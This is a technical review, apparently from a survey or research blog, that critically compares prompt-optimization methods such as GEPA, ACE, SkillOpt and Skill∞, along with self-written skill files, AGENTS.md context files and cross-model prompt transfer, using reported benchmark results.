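| C | 80 | 70 | 20 | 56.7 |

An optimizer that always improves the prompt with the best average would keep working on A. GEPA also keeps B, even though B has the lowest average, because no other prompt does as well on task 3. It drops C, which isn't the best on any task. GEPA picks prompts in proportion to the number of tasks they lead, so it picks A two-thirds of the time and B one-third. If B contains a rule that solves task 3, a later edit can build on that rule. The frontier only affects which prompts GEPA develops. If the search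 stopped now, GEPA would return A, the prompt with the best average.

When answers are scored only as right or wrong, prompts often tie, and each prompt counts as best on every example it solves. A prompt that solves 60% of the examples is therefore only slightly more likely to be picked than one that solves a different 50%.

Agrawal and colleagues tested this rule on four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B. GEPA gained an average of 12.4 points with Pareto selection, 6.1 when it always edited the prompt with the best average score, and 5.1 when it kept the top four prompts. The rest of the method stayed the same, so this is fair evidence for Pareto selection over those two alternatives. It is less clear how much of GEPA's gain depends on reading traces, because Chen's simple control, which learns nothing from earlier attempts, matched GEPA's average accuracy on GPT-4.1 Mini.

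An optional step called Merge takes two candidates with improvements in different modules and combines the improved modules into one program. This raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average gain from 12.2 to 13.3 points, but lowered Qwen3 8B's from 9.6 to 7.2. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the drop to using the same settings for both models, though they didn't test other settings.

### GEPA against GRPO and MIPROv2

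Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning method that trains a model's weights by comparing several outputs for the same problem. Because GRPO needs access to the weights, Agrawal and colleagues compared it with GEPA only on Qwen3 8B. They trained the model with GRPO for 500 steps, with 12 outputs for each of four problems per step, or 24,000 runs per benchmark. The table shows test scores and GEPA's total number of runs, including those on validation examples.

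| Benchmark | Seed | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GEPA's runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.33 | 43.33 | 55.33 | 62.33 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (precise instructions about the output) | 36.90 | 35.88 | 36.22 | 38.61 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (finding the documents to check a claim) | 35.33 | 38.67 | 47.33 | 52.33 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (delegating requests without leaking private data) | 80.82 | 86.66 | 81.55 | 91.85 | 2,426 |
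| AIME-2025 (competition math) | 27.33 | 38.00 | 20.00 | 32.00 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 51.26 | 46.60 | 51.95 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.23 | 48.91 | 47.84 | 54.85 | 3,936 |

GEPA's average is 5.9 points above GRPO's, and most of that comes from HotpotQA and HoVer. On both, GEPA's proposer received feedback listing the missing documents, while GRPO learned only from scores. GEPA's leads on IFBench and LiveBench-Math are within sampling error. GRPO did better on AIME-2025 by six points, but that test has only 30 questions, each asked five times, so the gap is nine answers out of 150.

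Agrawal and colleagues also report that GEPA used "up to 35x fewer rollouts" than GRPO. This figure comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. Counting all of its rollouts, GEPA used about a sixth as many as GRPO on average. The count excludes calls to the proposer, which can cost more than the rollouts when the proposer is a much larger model.

GRPO might also have improved with more training. Agrawal and colleagues note that recent work with GRPO often uses up to hundreds of thousands of runs, and in their comparison it had raised the HotpotQA score by only one point. They mostly trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole network, though training the whole network on a simplified version of HoVer left a similar gap. The results support GEPA when runs are expensive, but they don't show how it would compare with reinforcement learning given many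 more runs.

The comparison with MIPROv2 is more closely matched, because Agrawal and colleagues gave both optimizers the same number of runs to within about 10%. On GPT-4.1 Mini, MIPROv2 raised the average from 53.0 to 58.7, and GEPA raised it to 65.2. GEPA's prompts were also up to nine times shorter, since they contain instructions and no demonstrations. MIPROv2 didn't receive the written feedback, but two other optimizers that did, TextGrad and Trace, reached 59.1 and 56.3, which suggests that feedback alone doesn't explain GEPA's lead. Prompts that GEPA tuned on Qwen3 8B also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's scores.

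### When the gains disappear

*Explore More, Validate Less* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) compares a new optimizer with GEPA and MIPROv2, using Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B on five benchmarks each. GEPA beat the initial prompt in five of the ten cases, and MIPROv2 did so in six. Both made their largest gains on HotpotQA, where GEPA raised Qwen's score from 40.7% to 51.0%. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, GEPA lowered Qwen's score from 25.2% to 21.1%. Zhou and Cheng suggest that results may vary because each model wrote its own prompts. But Agrawal and colleagues had Qwen3 8B write its own prompts and still got large gains, so using a small model to write prompts can't be the whole explanation.

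In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (October 2026), Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues tested GEPA and a second optimizer, SkillOpt, on two newer models that reason before they answer, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. SkillOpt improves a skill file, here a page of instructions that the system always adds to the model's input. A proposer model reads scored runs and suggests a few additions, deletions or replacements. SkillOpt accepts an edit only if the edited file beats the best score so far on a separate set of selection questions. Claude Opus 4.8 was the proposer for both optimizers.

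On 250 held-out problems from MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, GEPA raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 85.2% to 90.8% and Qwen's from 82.8% to 90.4%. On 500 held-out HotpotQA questions, neither optimizer improved on the one-line seed prompt. GEPA returned the seed unchanged for Qwen. SkillOpt's file lowered F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, by 6.2 points on DeepSeek and 3.2 on Qwen. A prompt that Giummarra and colleagues wrote by hand also lowered F1 by more than two points on each model.

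GEPA's 20-point gain on HotpotQA with Qwen3 8B does not contradict this result, because the two tasks were different. Agrawal and colleagues' program had to find the documents itself, and its seed prompt gave no advice on how to search. Giummarra and colleagues gave their models ten paragraphs, including the two they needed, and both models already had F1 scores above 81 with the seed prompt. A prompt optimizer can gain at most the difference between the seed's score and the best score any prompt could reach. Nobody can measure that difference directly, but a strong seed score and a failed attempt to improve the prompt by hand suggest that the difference is small.

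Several of these runs seemed successful during optimization. To estimate how large a gain luck alone could produce, Giummarra and colleagues started with the question-by-question differences between the chosen prompt and the seed. They removed the average gain, flipped the signs at random and kept the best of several simulated candidates, then repeated this 20,000 times. The table shows the results for DeepSeek in points. The GEPA rows use a composite of accuracy, format and completed calls, and the SkillOpt rows use F1 or accuracy.

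| Run | Candidates compared | Gain during selection | Gain from luck: median (95th percentile) | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 9 | +1.3 | 2.6 (4.6) | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 20 | +0.8 | 5.9 (9.1) | −6.2 |
| GEPA, MATH-500 | 3 | +6.0 | 1.9 (4.9) | +4.4 |
| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | 20 | +6.0 | 6.2 (9.8) | +0.4 |

GEPA and SkillOpt both gained 6.0 points on MATH-500 during selection, but GEPA compared only three candidates on 100 problems, while SkillOpt compared 20 on 50. Only GEPA's gain was larger than chance would usually produce, and only that gain carried over to the test. Even a large selection gain can mislead. With Qwen on HotpotQA, SkillOpt raised F1 from 62.0 to 77.6 on the selection questions, yet the finished file did worse than the seed on the test. The seed's selection score of 62.0 is also odd, because it scored 82.2 on test questions from the same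 dataset. That gap is too wide to be chance with 100 questions, so the selection and test scores may not be comparable.

Giummarra and colleagues also broke down GEPA's gain on MATH-500 for DeepSeek. Eighteen answers changed from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. In 12 of the 18, the model had reached its output limit under the seed prompt before giving an answer. In the other six, the original answer was mathematically correct but not in the form the scorer expected. They found no case in which GEPA's prompt had corrected faulty mathematics. That prompt instructed the model to output only the final answer, keep exact values and follow the benchmark's format for multiple-choice questions. The gain is useful to anyone who needs complete answers in that format, but it isn't evidence of better mathematical reasoning. Giummarra and colleagues didn't publish the same breakdown for Qwen.

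The DeepSeek results come from one optimization run per benchmark and method. For Qwen, Giummarra and colleagues ran the whole procedure twice, and three of the four optimized texts differed between runs. SkillOpt lost 0.3 points on HotpotQA in the first run and 3.2 in the second. GEPA gained 4.8 points on MATH-500 in the first run and 7.6 in the second, but server problems make the first figure unreliable. In that run, 40 of the 250 calls failed under the seed prompt and 26 under GEPA's, a difference large enough to account for the entire gain.

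## How agents write instructions for themselves, and whether these help

GEPA and SkillOpt test a new text on examples before accepting it. Agents that write notes for themselves often skip this step and put the lessons they draw from reviewing their work straight into their input for the next task.

In this invented example of the loop, an agent must call a payment app's API to add up what a user spent last month.

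1. The agent acts. It requests the user's transactions, adds them up and reports a total, which fails a check.
2. It reviews the trace and finds that the app returns 20 transactions at a time. It had read only the first 20.
3. It drafts a rule: "Keep requesting pages until the app returns an empty one."
4. It merges the rule into a file that contains its earlier rules.
5. At the start of the next task, the surrounding program loads the file into the agent's input.

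The agent may misread the trace and write a rule against the wrong mistake, or damage older rules while adding the new one. A wrong or unsafe rule then stays in the file until someone notices it.

### Agentic Context Engineering

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a detailed version of this loop, called ACE. ACE maintains a playbook, an operating procedure drawn from an agent's past runs and placed in its prompt. It uses three roles, all filled by DeepSeek-V3.1 in the main experiments. The generator attempts a task and marks which playbook entries helped or misled it. The reflector reads the trace, along with the correct answer if available, and extracts lessons, which it can refine up to five times. The curator turns the lessons into a few short playbook entries.

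Ordinary code then merges these entries into the playbook, so the model never rewrites the whole text. Each entry has an identifier, two counters for how often the generator marked it helpful or harmful, and a small piece of content such as a strategy or a common mistake. The code appends new entries and updates old ones in place. It also removes near-duplicates by comparing their embeddings, which are vectors that are close together when texts have similar meanings.

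Zhang and colleagues chose itemized edits because of a failure they call context collapse. They observed it in Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier method in which the model rewrites all its notes at every step. They ran it on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps such as email. After 60 steps, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed the notes to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the agent's 63.7% without notes.

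This single case doesn't show how often collapse happens. GEPA also replaces a whole prompt at a time, but it scores every replacement and would normally discard one that had lost this much. A method that keeps rewrites without testing them lacks this protection. With itemized edits, a bad update can damage only the entries it changes.

The table shows how ACE performed when it built a playbook from training tasks and then used it unchanged on the test. The AppWorld column averages four success measures. The finance column averages two benchmarks based on company reports.

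| Method | Correct answers available while writing | AppWorld | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added text | – | 42.4 | 69.1 |
| GEPA | Yes | 46.4 | 72.5 |
| ACE | Yes | 59.4 | 81.9 |
| ACE | No | 57.2 | 77.1 |

On AppWorld, ACE scored only about two points lower without correct answers to learn from, because running the code gives the reflector feedback on whether a step worked. The finance tasks provide less of this feedback. In one of them, FiNER, the model labels items in financial filings with one of 139 categories. ACE gained 7.6 points on FiNER with correct answers and 0.4 without them. When it kept updating the playbook during the test without correct answers, it scored 3.4 points below the unaided model. Zhang and colleagues attribute such losses to misleading signals that pollute the playbook.

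The paper also reports that ACE scored 59.5 and Dynamic Cheatsheet 51.9 when both updated their notes during the AppWorld test. But that ACE run began with a playbook built from the training tasks. Starting from nothing, ACE scored 56.1, so its lead under more equal conditions is about four points. In another test, ACE kept 12.7 of its 17 points of improvement without the reflector or repeated passes over the training tasks, so much of the benefit seems to come from simply accumulating entries.

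ACE doesn't test a new entry before keeping it, and its counters record harm only after an entry has been in use. Skipping this test means ACE needs fewer runs. It built its AppWorld playbook in 357, while GEPA needed 1,434. ACE also beat GEPA by 13 points on that benchmark, so text can help a great deal without passing a test first. But ACE had the advantage of learning from real attempts at similar tasks, and AppWorld suits a long reference text with details of how each app works. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that short instructions often work better for tasks such as HotpotQA.

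### Skill files written before any attempt

Many agents write instructions with even less feedback than ACE receives. A skill file contains instructions for one kind of task that an agent loads when it judges them relevant. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual format as a folder with a SKILL.md file and optional scripts, templates and reference documents. The agent sees only each skill's name and one-line description until it opens the file. Li and colleagues counted about two million public skills, with a median length of roughly 1,200 tokens for the main file.

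Li and colleagues' benchmark has 87 tasks, such as finding river stations at risk of flooding or analyzing hedge fund filings. Fixed tests determine whether each attempt passes. Every task comes with skill files that people selected for it, which Li and colleagues call curated. Across 18 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent, these files raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%.

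For three of the combinations, Li and colleagues also had the agents write their own skill files. In a first session, the agent received the task's instructions and working environment but was told to write reusable skills instead of solving the task. It used Anthropic's skill-creator, a skill for writing skills. In a second session, the agent attempted the task with the new files but without the first session's reasoning in its input.

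| Skill files | Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | Codex, GPT-5.5 | Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 46.8 | 36.0 |
| Self-written | 34.9 (−8.1) | 35.5 (−11.3) | 24.5 (−11.5) |
| Curated | 61.2 (+18.2) | 66.5 (+19.7) | 60.8 (+24.8) |

An earlier version of SkillsBench found that self-written files lowered scores by only 1.3 points on average. Neither version found a benefit, but the size of the loss seems to depend heavily on the set-up. Missing trials may also contribute to the loss. Of the 261 trials per agent in the self-written condition, Claude Code and Codex are missing 3 each, and Gemini CLI is missing 8. If these were counted as failures, they explain at most one point of the loss for Claude Code and Codex, and at most three for Gemini CLI.

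Li and colleagues audited a small number of runs, mostly from tasks with extreme differences between conditions. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini CLI runs, the second session never listed, read or mentioned the new skill files. This explains the lack of gain, but it can hardly explain a loss of 11 points. If the audited runs are typical, some of the loss for these two agents must come from something other than the content of the files.

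The audit of Claude Code points to a problem with the procedure. The writing and solving sessions shared one trial. On a task about converting 3D models, the writing took up the whole trial before the solver had produced anything, so a better skill file wouldn't have prevented the failure. The writer had already made a correct conversion, but left it in a temporary folder because it had been told not to solve the task.

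Other failures did come from the text. On a task that required finding the mass of a scanned object, the writer assumed that the scan's coordinates were in millimeters and built the conversion into a script. In both runs, the solver used the script without checking it and reported a mass that was off by a factor of a thousand. The curated file warns against this assumption. But the example is less clear than it looks, because the benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept the millimeter reading as well.

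The clearest success for a self-written file is also weak evidence of reusable knowledge, because the file was close to an answer key for one task. The agent that wrote it had worked in the task's own environment, and the file named the faulty parts of a web app and the page elements that the tests inspect. The solver passed every time with this file and never with the curated files, which give general advice.

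The gains from curated files are probably larger than an average human-written file would bring, because Li and colleagues took their skill files from the top quarter of a quality rating and rejected tasks on which the files made no measurable difference. This selection widens the gap between curated and self-written files, but it doesn't explain why agents did worse with self-written files than with none.

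Even the curated files lowered the average pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. Some of these files prescribed a complicated procedure where a simple one would have worked. Tasks with short or medium-length files gained 19 to 21.5 points, while those with the longest files gained 0.7. Only five tasks had the longest files, but the result is a reason to doubt that the long, detailed text used in ACE is better in general.

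### Context files for coding agents

A context file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, is a file in a software project that a coding agent loads at the start of each session. It usually describes the project's layout, the tools to use, and how to run the tests. Developers write some of these files by hand, but several coding agents also have a command, often called `/init`, that makes the agent explore the project and write the file itself. As with the self-written files in SkillsBench, the agent writes this file without feedback from earlier attempts.

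In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four coding agents with and without context files. They used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, which draws on popular Python projects that have no context files. They also built a new set of 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written one. An agent succeeds if the project's tests pass after its change. Each agent attempted each task once per condition, so scores on the new set have standard errors of about four points.

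| Agent and model, new set of tasks | No file | Model-written | Developer-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2 | 65.2 | 70.3 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 Mini | 54.3 | 50.7 | 55.8 |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7 | 47.1 | 53.6 |
| Average | 59.6 | 57.8 | 62.0 |

Model-written files lowered the average success rate by about 2 points here and by 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite, while developer-written files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these changes is statistically significant. The four-point gap between developer-written and model-written files is significant (p = 0.038), but it is one of four comparisons, so it is only moderate evidence that people write better context files than models do.

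The effect on cost is clearer. Model-written files raised the average cost of a task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on the new set, and developer-written files also raised it. With either kind, agents ran more tests and searched and read more files. GPT-5.2 also used 14% to 22% more tokens on reasoning. When Gloaguen and colleagues removed the section on testing from the model-written files, GPT-5.2's costs fell by about a fifth on the new set, and its success rate did not change significantly.

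Agents mostly did what the files told them. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the context file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not. Part of that gap may arise because the files that mention uv belong to projects that use it. The extra testing and searching is better evidence because it comes from comparing the same agents on the same tasks with and without a file. Failure to follow instructions therefore doesn't explain why the files helped so little.

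More likely, the agents could already find most of the information. Nearly all files written by three of the four models included an overview of the project, but these overviews did not help agents reach the relevant code in fewer steps. In another test, Gloaguen and colleagues generated the model-written files first and then deleted the rest of the project's documentation. These files then raised the success rate by 2.7 points on average and did better than developer-written ones. This fits the view that models mainly summarize what is already in the project, while developers add things that are not written down elsewhere. Using a stronger model to write the files made no consistent difference.

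Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, found that these files reduced an agent's running time and output rather than increasing them. They had Codex, with a GPT-5.2 model, redo 124 small code changes from ten projects, with and without the developers' AGENTS.md file. With the file, the median time fell from 99 to 70 seconds and the median output from 2,925 to 2,440 tokens. The median number of input tokens hardly changed.

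This is hard to reconcile with Gloaguen and colleagues' results, in which Codex with GPT-5.2 took more steps and cost more with developer-written files. The choice of tasks may matter, since Lulla and colleagues used only changes of up to 100 lines in at most five files. They also used only context files that covered the project's purpose, structure and conventions, and they didn't measure whether the code was correct. They checked 50 of the results to confirm that these were real attempts, but that would not reveal whether an agent had saved time by testing less.

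### Adding tests and selection

In October 2026, Tao, Wu and colleagues reported in *Skill∞* that skill files written by an agent could beat curated ones. Their method starts from a generic skill file with no knowledge of the task. An optimizing agent runs it on training tasks, reads the traces, and writes one or two revised versions, each with a prediction of what the change will fix. It then gets a score for each version on validation tasks. A separate reviewer, which doesn't see the optimizer's reasoning, rejects versions that make no substantive change or that the agent never opened. The optimizer chooses which version to keep or develop further and can create up to four in total.

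The optimizer's own procedure is also a skill file. Before the main experiment, the optimizer followed this file to improve the file itself on a few practice problems. The table shows pass rates on 83 SkillsBench tasks, all run with Codex and the GPT-6 Luna model.

| Skill files | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5 |
| Self-written, untested | 42.9 |
| Written with skill-creator | 48.0 |
| Curated | 56.4 |
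| Skill∞, original procedure | 55.9 |
| Skill∞, improved procedure | 60.7 |

These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Li and colleagues. Tao and colleagues used a different model and counted an attempt as passed if it earned any positive reward, whereas SkillsBench normally requires every test to pass. Self-written files lowered their agent's score by 2.6 points, much less than the 8 to 11.5 points in SkillsBench. Their agent wrote and used its skills in the same trial, so it was presumably less likely to overlook them.

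The 4.3-point lead over curated files is also fragile, because most of it comes from five mathematics tasks on which Skill∞ scored 92% against 40%. Without those tasks, the lead would be about 1.3 points. Skill∞ also did better in software engineering, media and industrial tasks, while curated files did better in cybersecurity, natural science and finance. Skill∞ still led by 5.3 points with another model and by 3.6 with different agent software, which makes pure luck less likely. But the comparison also favors Skill∞ because it tuned its files on the model that would use them, and the curated files had no such tuning.

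The gap between untested self-written files and Skill∞ is much larger, at 13 points even with the original procedure. Testing and selection are an obvious explanation, but the optimizer also had more information. It could read traces of failed attempts, the tests for the training tasks, and their reference solutions. Agents that write a skill file in advance have none of these.

One of Tao and colleagues' examples shows how much that information can matter. The task was to export the parts of a 3D scene as separate files, and the agent failed every test trial with the original skill file. The optimizer read the program that generates the correct answers for the training task and found how the program assigns each shape to a part and which coordinates it uses. It added both rules to the skill file, along with a script that applies them, and the agent then passed all five test trials. The rules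 carried over because the test followed the same conventions. Tao and colleagues took their training tasks from an earlier project and don't report how closely those tasks resemble the test tasks in general.

Tao and colleagues varied how many versions of the skill file the optimizer could create, which helps separate the effect of selection from that of information. On a subset of tasks, the agent passed 12.5% of trials without a skill file, 47.5% when the optimizer could create one version, and 82.5% when it could create eight. With one version there is almost nothing to select from, so most of the first 35-point gain probably came from what the optimizer learned from the traces and tests. The next 35 points came from having more versions, which allows both more selection and more revision. These numbers overstate the method's typical benefit, because the analysis used tasks where the researchers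 knew it had worked well.

The optimizer's rule for accepting new versions also seems to matter. The original procedure accepted 83% of new versions that only tied with the previous one. The improved procedure accepts a tie only if the trace shows progress on the failure the change was meant to fix, and it accepted 54% of ties. Tao and colleagues credit this stricter standard with the rise from 55.9% to 60.7%, though other parts of the procedure also changed.

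Testing every edit doesn't guarantee a better file, as SkillOpt's losses on HotpotQA showed. ACE made large gains on AppWorld without any such test. These results suggest that informative feedback on realistic tasks matters at least as much as testing edits before accepting them. Measuring the two effects separately would require giving several writers the same traces and reference solutions, and using a score to decide which edits to keep for only half of the writers.

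## Optimized prompts on models they were not tuned for

Most of the gains described so far come from tests on the model that the optimizer used. In 2023, *Prompt Engineering a Prompt Engineer* reported that prompts tuned by OPRO and other optimizers did not reliably carry over to other models. By 2026, several groups had run tuned prompts on many newer models, with results ranging from frequent losses to nearly universal gains. The results differ partly because some groups compare the transferred prompt with the seed prompt, while others compare it with a native prompt.

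### Every prompt on every model

Lesort and colleagues took the best chess prompt from each of seven models and ran it unchanged on the other seven models in their study. The eighth model, GPT-5.6 Luna, contributed no prompt because its best one was the unchanged seed. Of the 49 scores, 31 were higher than with the seed prompt, 16 were lower and 2 were the same.

Many of the changes are small. The smallest gain from the prompt tuned on Jev 1.13, the system that picks from a list of legal moves, was 0.18 points, or one more puzzle out of 559. If the prompts had no effect, gains and losses would be equally likely, and 31 gains out of 47 changes would be about two standard deviations above the expected number. But seven of those gains come from Jev's prompt. The other prompts produced 24 gains and 16 losses, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in four.

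The prompt with the largest gain on its own model lowered the scores of five of the seven other models. It was tuned for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, which gained 7.6 points on average with an optimizer called SIMBA. Worked examples may explain the losses. They make up 78% of the text in SIMBA's prompts for Flash Lite, and the other optimizers that did well on that model also add them, but they don't help every model. BootstrapFewShot, which adds worked examples and leaves the instruction unchanged, raised Flash Lite's score from 26.3% to 32.4%. It lowered Luna's from 31.7% to 23.2%, even though it had built the examples from Luna's own successful runs. Three other models also scored lower with it.

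Jev's prompt raised the scores of all seven other models, although Jev solves only 7% of the puzzles with the seed prompt. One possible reason is that Jev can't return an illegal or unreadable move, so all its failures are legal but bad moves. A prompt written in response to these failures would contain advice about chess instead of fixes for one model's formatting problems. Lesort and colleagues did not test this explanation.

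In *Surrogate Fidelity*, a study of when tests on an open model can explain a closed one, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) built a larger matrix of prompts and models. They used GEPA to tune a system prompt separately for each of 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. The problems came from the third round of ANLI, a difficult dataset in which the model decides whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it or does neither. Each model then answered 400 test problems with every other model's prompt, and accuracy averaged 1.4 points lower than with the untuned prompt.

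With a transferred prompt, a recipient model gave the same answer as before on 90.4% of the problems, so a typical result rests on about 38 changed answers. With so few changes, a gain or loss of up to about three points could be due to chance. Each GEPA run also lasted only 20 steps, with batches of 20 problems, so the searches may not have found much worth transferring.

Chlenski and colleagues compared the models' log-odds, the logarithms of the ratios between the probabilities of two answers. Tuned prompts made different models' log-odds somewhat more alike, raising the average $r^2$ between pairs of models from 0.385 to 0.48. But the same prompt affected different problems in different models, since the changes it caused in one model's log-odds hardly predicted the changes it caused in another's (average $r^2$ between 0.04 and 0.09).

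Chlenski and colleagues also report that a transferred prompt often moves the recipient's log-odds toward those of the source model. For Qwen 2.5 14B, the average correlation is 0.71. Let $x$ be the recipient's original log-odds on a problem, $x'$ its log-odds with the new prompt, and $y$ the source model's original log-odds. The correlation is between $y - x$ and $x' - x$, and it is weaker evidence than it seems because $x$ appears in both. A prompt that only made the recipient less confident would pull every $x'$ toward zero and could produce a positive correlation even if the source model had no influence.

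### A test with about 36 questions

In *Beyond the Answer*, Pandey, Ye and Li (2026) conclude that optimized prompts contain "local" logic, meaning reasoning methods that work for one model and fail on others. They tuned prompts on DeepSeek-V3.2 with their own version of GEPA and ran them on three other models. The benchmarks were algebra problems that require a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

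Every reported percentage is a multiple of 1/36, so each benchmark probably had 36 test questions. The table shows the results as correct answers out of 36. The hand-written prompt includes an instruction to reason step by step and detailed advice.

| Model and benchmark | Seed | Tuned on DeepSeek | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, algebra | 33 | 36 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, GPQA | 32 | 34 | 33 |
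| GPT-5.4 Mini, algebra | 18 | 22 | 17 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, GPQA | 32 | 33 | 33 |
| GLM 5, algebra | 33 | 34 | 35 |
| GLM 5, GPQA | 32 | 33 | 31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, algebra | 18 | 18 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPQA | 29 | 29 | 30 |

Pandey and colleagues base their conclusion partly on the three cases in which the hand-written prompt beat the transferred one, each time by one question. The transferred prompts beat the seed in four of the six cases and tied it in the other two. The largest gain over the seed was four questions, on GPT-5.4 Mini. DeepSeek gained three in algebra, the most it could have gained, because it then had every answer right.

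Some of what GEPA added should help any model, such as the later algebra prompts' warnings about common Lean syntax errors and their suggestions of theorems for particular kinds of problem. This doesn't prove that the prompts transfer well, because a gain of seven correct answers out of 216 is also small. A claim about model-specific reasoning needs evidence of regret, but Pandey and colleagues tuned no prompts on the three recipient models, so their data can't be used to measure it.

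### From a cheaper model to a stronger one

The clearest early success is in the GEPA paper. Agrawal and colleagues took prompts that GEPA had tuned on Qwen3 8B and ran them on GPT-4.1 Mini, a stronger model. The average transfer gain over the seed prompts was 9.0 points. GEPA's native prompts, tuned on GPT-4.1 Mini itself, gained 12.2 points, so the regret was 3.2 points and the transferred prompts kept about three-quarters of the native gain. The transferred prompts also beat those that MIPROv2 and two other optimizers had tuned directly on GPT-4.1 Mini.

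Oved and colleagues at IBM Research use this kind of transfer to save money. They run the GEPA search with a strong proposer and a cheap scoring model, which answers the validation questions. They then deploy the finished prompt on a model more expensive than the scoring model.

The cost of a search shows why the scoring model is the one to make cheap. Suppose the proposer writes $A$ prompts, $K$ of them pass a first test on $b$ examples, and the validation set has $N$ examples. With $c$ for the cost of one call, the search costs roughly

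$$C \approx (KN + 2Ab)\,c_{\text{score}} + A\,c_{\text{propose}}$$

The factor of two is there because GEPA runs both the old and the new prompt on the $b$ examples. For example, if GEPA proposes 40 prompts, first tests each on 3 examples, and then runs the 10 that pass on 300 validation examples, it makes 3,240 calls to the scoring model but only 40 to the proposer. In the IBM experiments, more than 96% of the tokens went to answering questions, but the proposer still accounted for a median of 27% of the cost of a cheap search because its tokens are much more expensive.

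Oved and colleagues used four of the benchmarks from the GEPA paper and three scoring models: GPT-4.1 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a self-hosted Qwen3-8B. They paired the scoring models with Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro as the proposer, and deployed the resulting prompts on six more expensive models. For comparison, they ran native searches on five of the six, in which the same model answered the questions and proposed the prompts. All scores are averages over three searches.

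The table shows some of the results. Searches that used GPT-4.1 Nano as the scoring model produced the prompts for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and a search that used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite produced the prompt for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

| Recipient and task | Seed | Transferred | Native | Transfer gain | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, HotpotQA | 29.2 | 53.7 | 52.8 | +24.5 | −0.9 |
| Haiku, IFBench | 21.3 | 54.6 | 47.1 | +33.3 | −7.5 |
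| Haiku, LiveBench-Math | 63.0 | 69.5 | 68.9 | +6.5 | −0.6 |
| Haiku, HoVer | 48.0 | 58.3 | 62.1 | +10.3 | 3.8 |
| Luna, HotpotQA | 39.6 | 59.4 | 50.4 | +19.8 | −9.0 |
| Luna, IFBench | 64.3 | 67.9 | 66.6 | +3.6 | −1.3 |
| Luna, LiveBench-Math | 72.1 | 75.2 | 76.4 | +3.1 | 1.2 |
| Luna, HoVer | 51.7 | 63.6 | 64.8 | +11.9 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, IFBench | 73.1 | 69.7 | 71.2 | −3.4 | 1.5 |

The transferred prompt scored at least as high as the native one in 36 of 48 comparisons. Its largest shortfall was 3.8 points, or 6.1% of the native score, on HoVer with Haiku. It outscored the seed prompt in 47 of the 48 comparisons. The exception was IFBench on Gemini 3.5 Flash, where the native prompt also scored below the seed.

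On average, the transferred prompts scored 2.8% higher than the native ones (95% confidence interval 1.3% to 4.4%). That interval is probably too narrow, because the 48 comparisons are not independent. They come from only 20 combinations of task, scoring model and proposer, and many share the same native score. When Oved and colleagues gave less weight to the noisier results, the average fell slightly below zero. The data therefore fit rough equality between transferred and native prompts better than an advantage for transferred ones.

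Of the 36 successes, 20 came from the 24 comparisons that used searches with Qwen3-8B, and 16 came from the 24 that used searches with the paid scoring models. If transferred and native prompts were equally good, the transferred prompt would come out ahead by chance about half the time.

On IFBench, the transferred prompt scored 27.3 points higher on Luna than on GPT-4.1 Nano. The seed prompt scored 26.9 points higher on Luna, so nearly all of the increase comes from Luna being the more capable model.

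### How much the proposer contributes

The IBM comparison favors the transferred prompts in one respect, because a strong model proposed them while the recipient had to propose its own native prompts. In a further experiment on IFBench, Oved and colleagues varied the proposer and the scoring model separately. They tried a cheap and an expensive scoring model, each with a weaker and a stronger proposer, and ran all the finished prompts on Haiku. They also ran the prompts scored by the cheap model, GPT-4.1 Nano, on that model itself.

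| Scoring model | Proposer | Score on Nano | Score on Haiku | Search cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | Haiku | 41.2 | 39.5 | $1.95 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | Sonnet 5 | 40.2 | 54.6 | $3.11 |
| Haiku | Haiku | – | 47.1 | $22.17 |
| Haiku | Sonnet 5 | – | 56.0 | $28.52 |

The stronger proposer raised the score on Haiku by 15 points when Nano was the scoring model and by 9 points when Haiku was. When Sonnet 5 wrote the prompts, using Nano instead of Haiku as the scoring model lowered the score by only 1.4 points.

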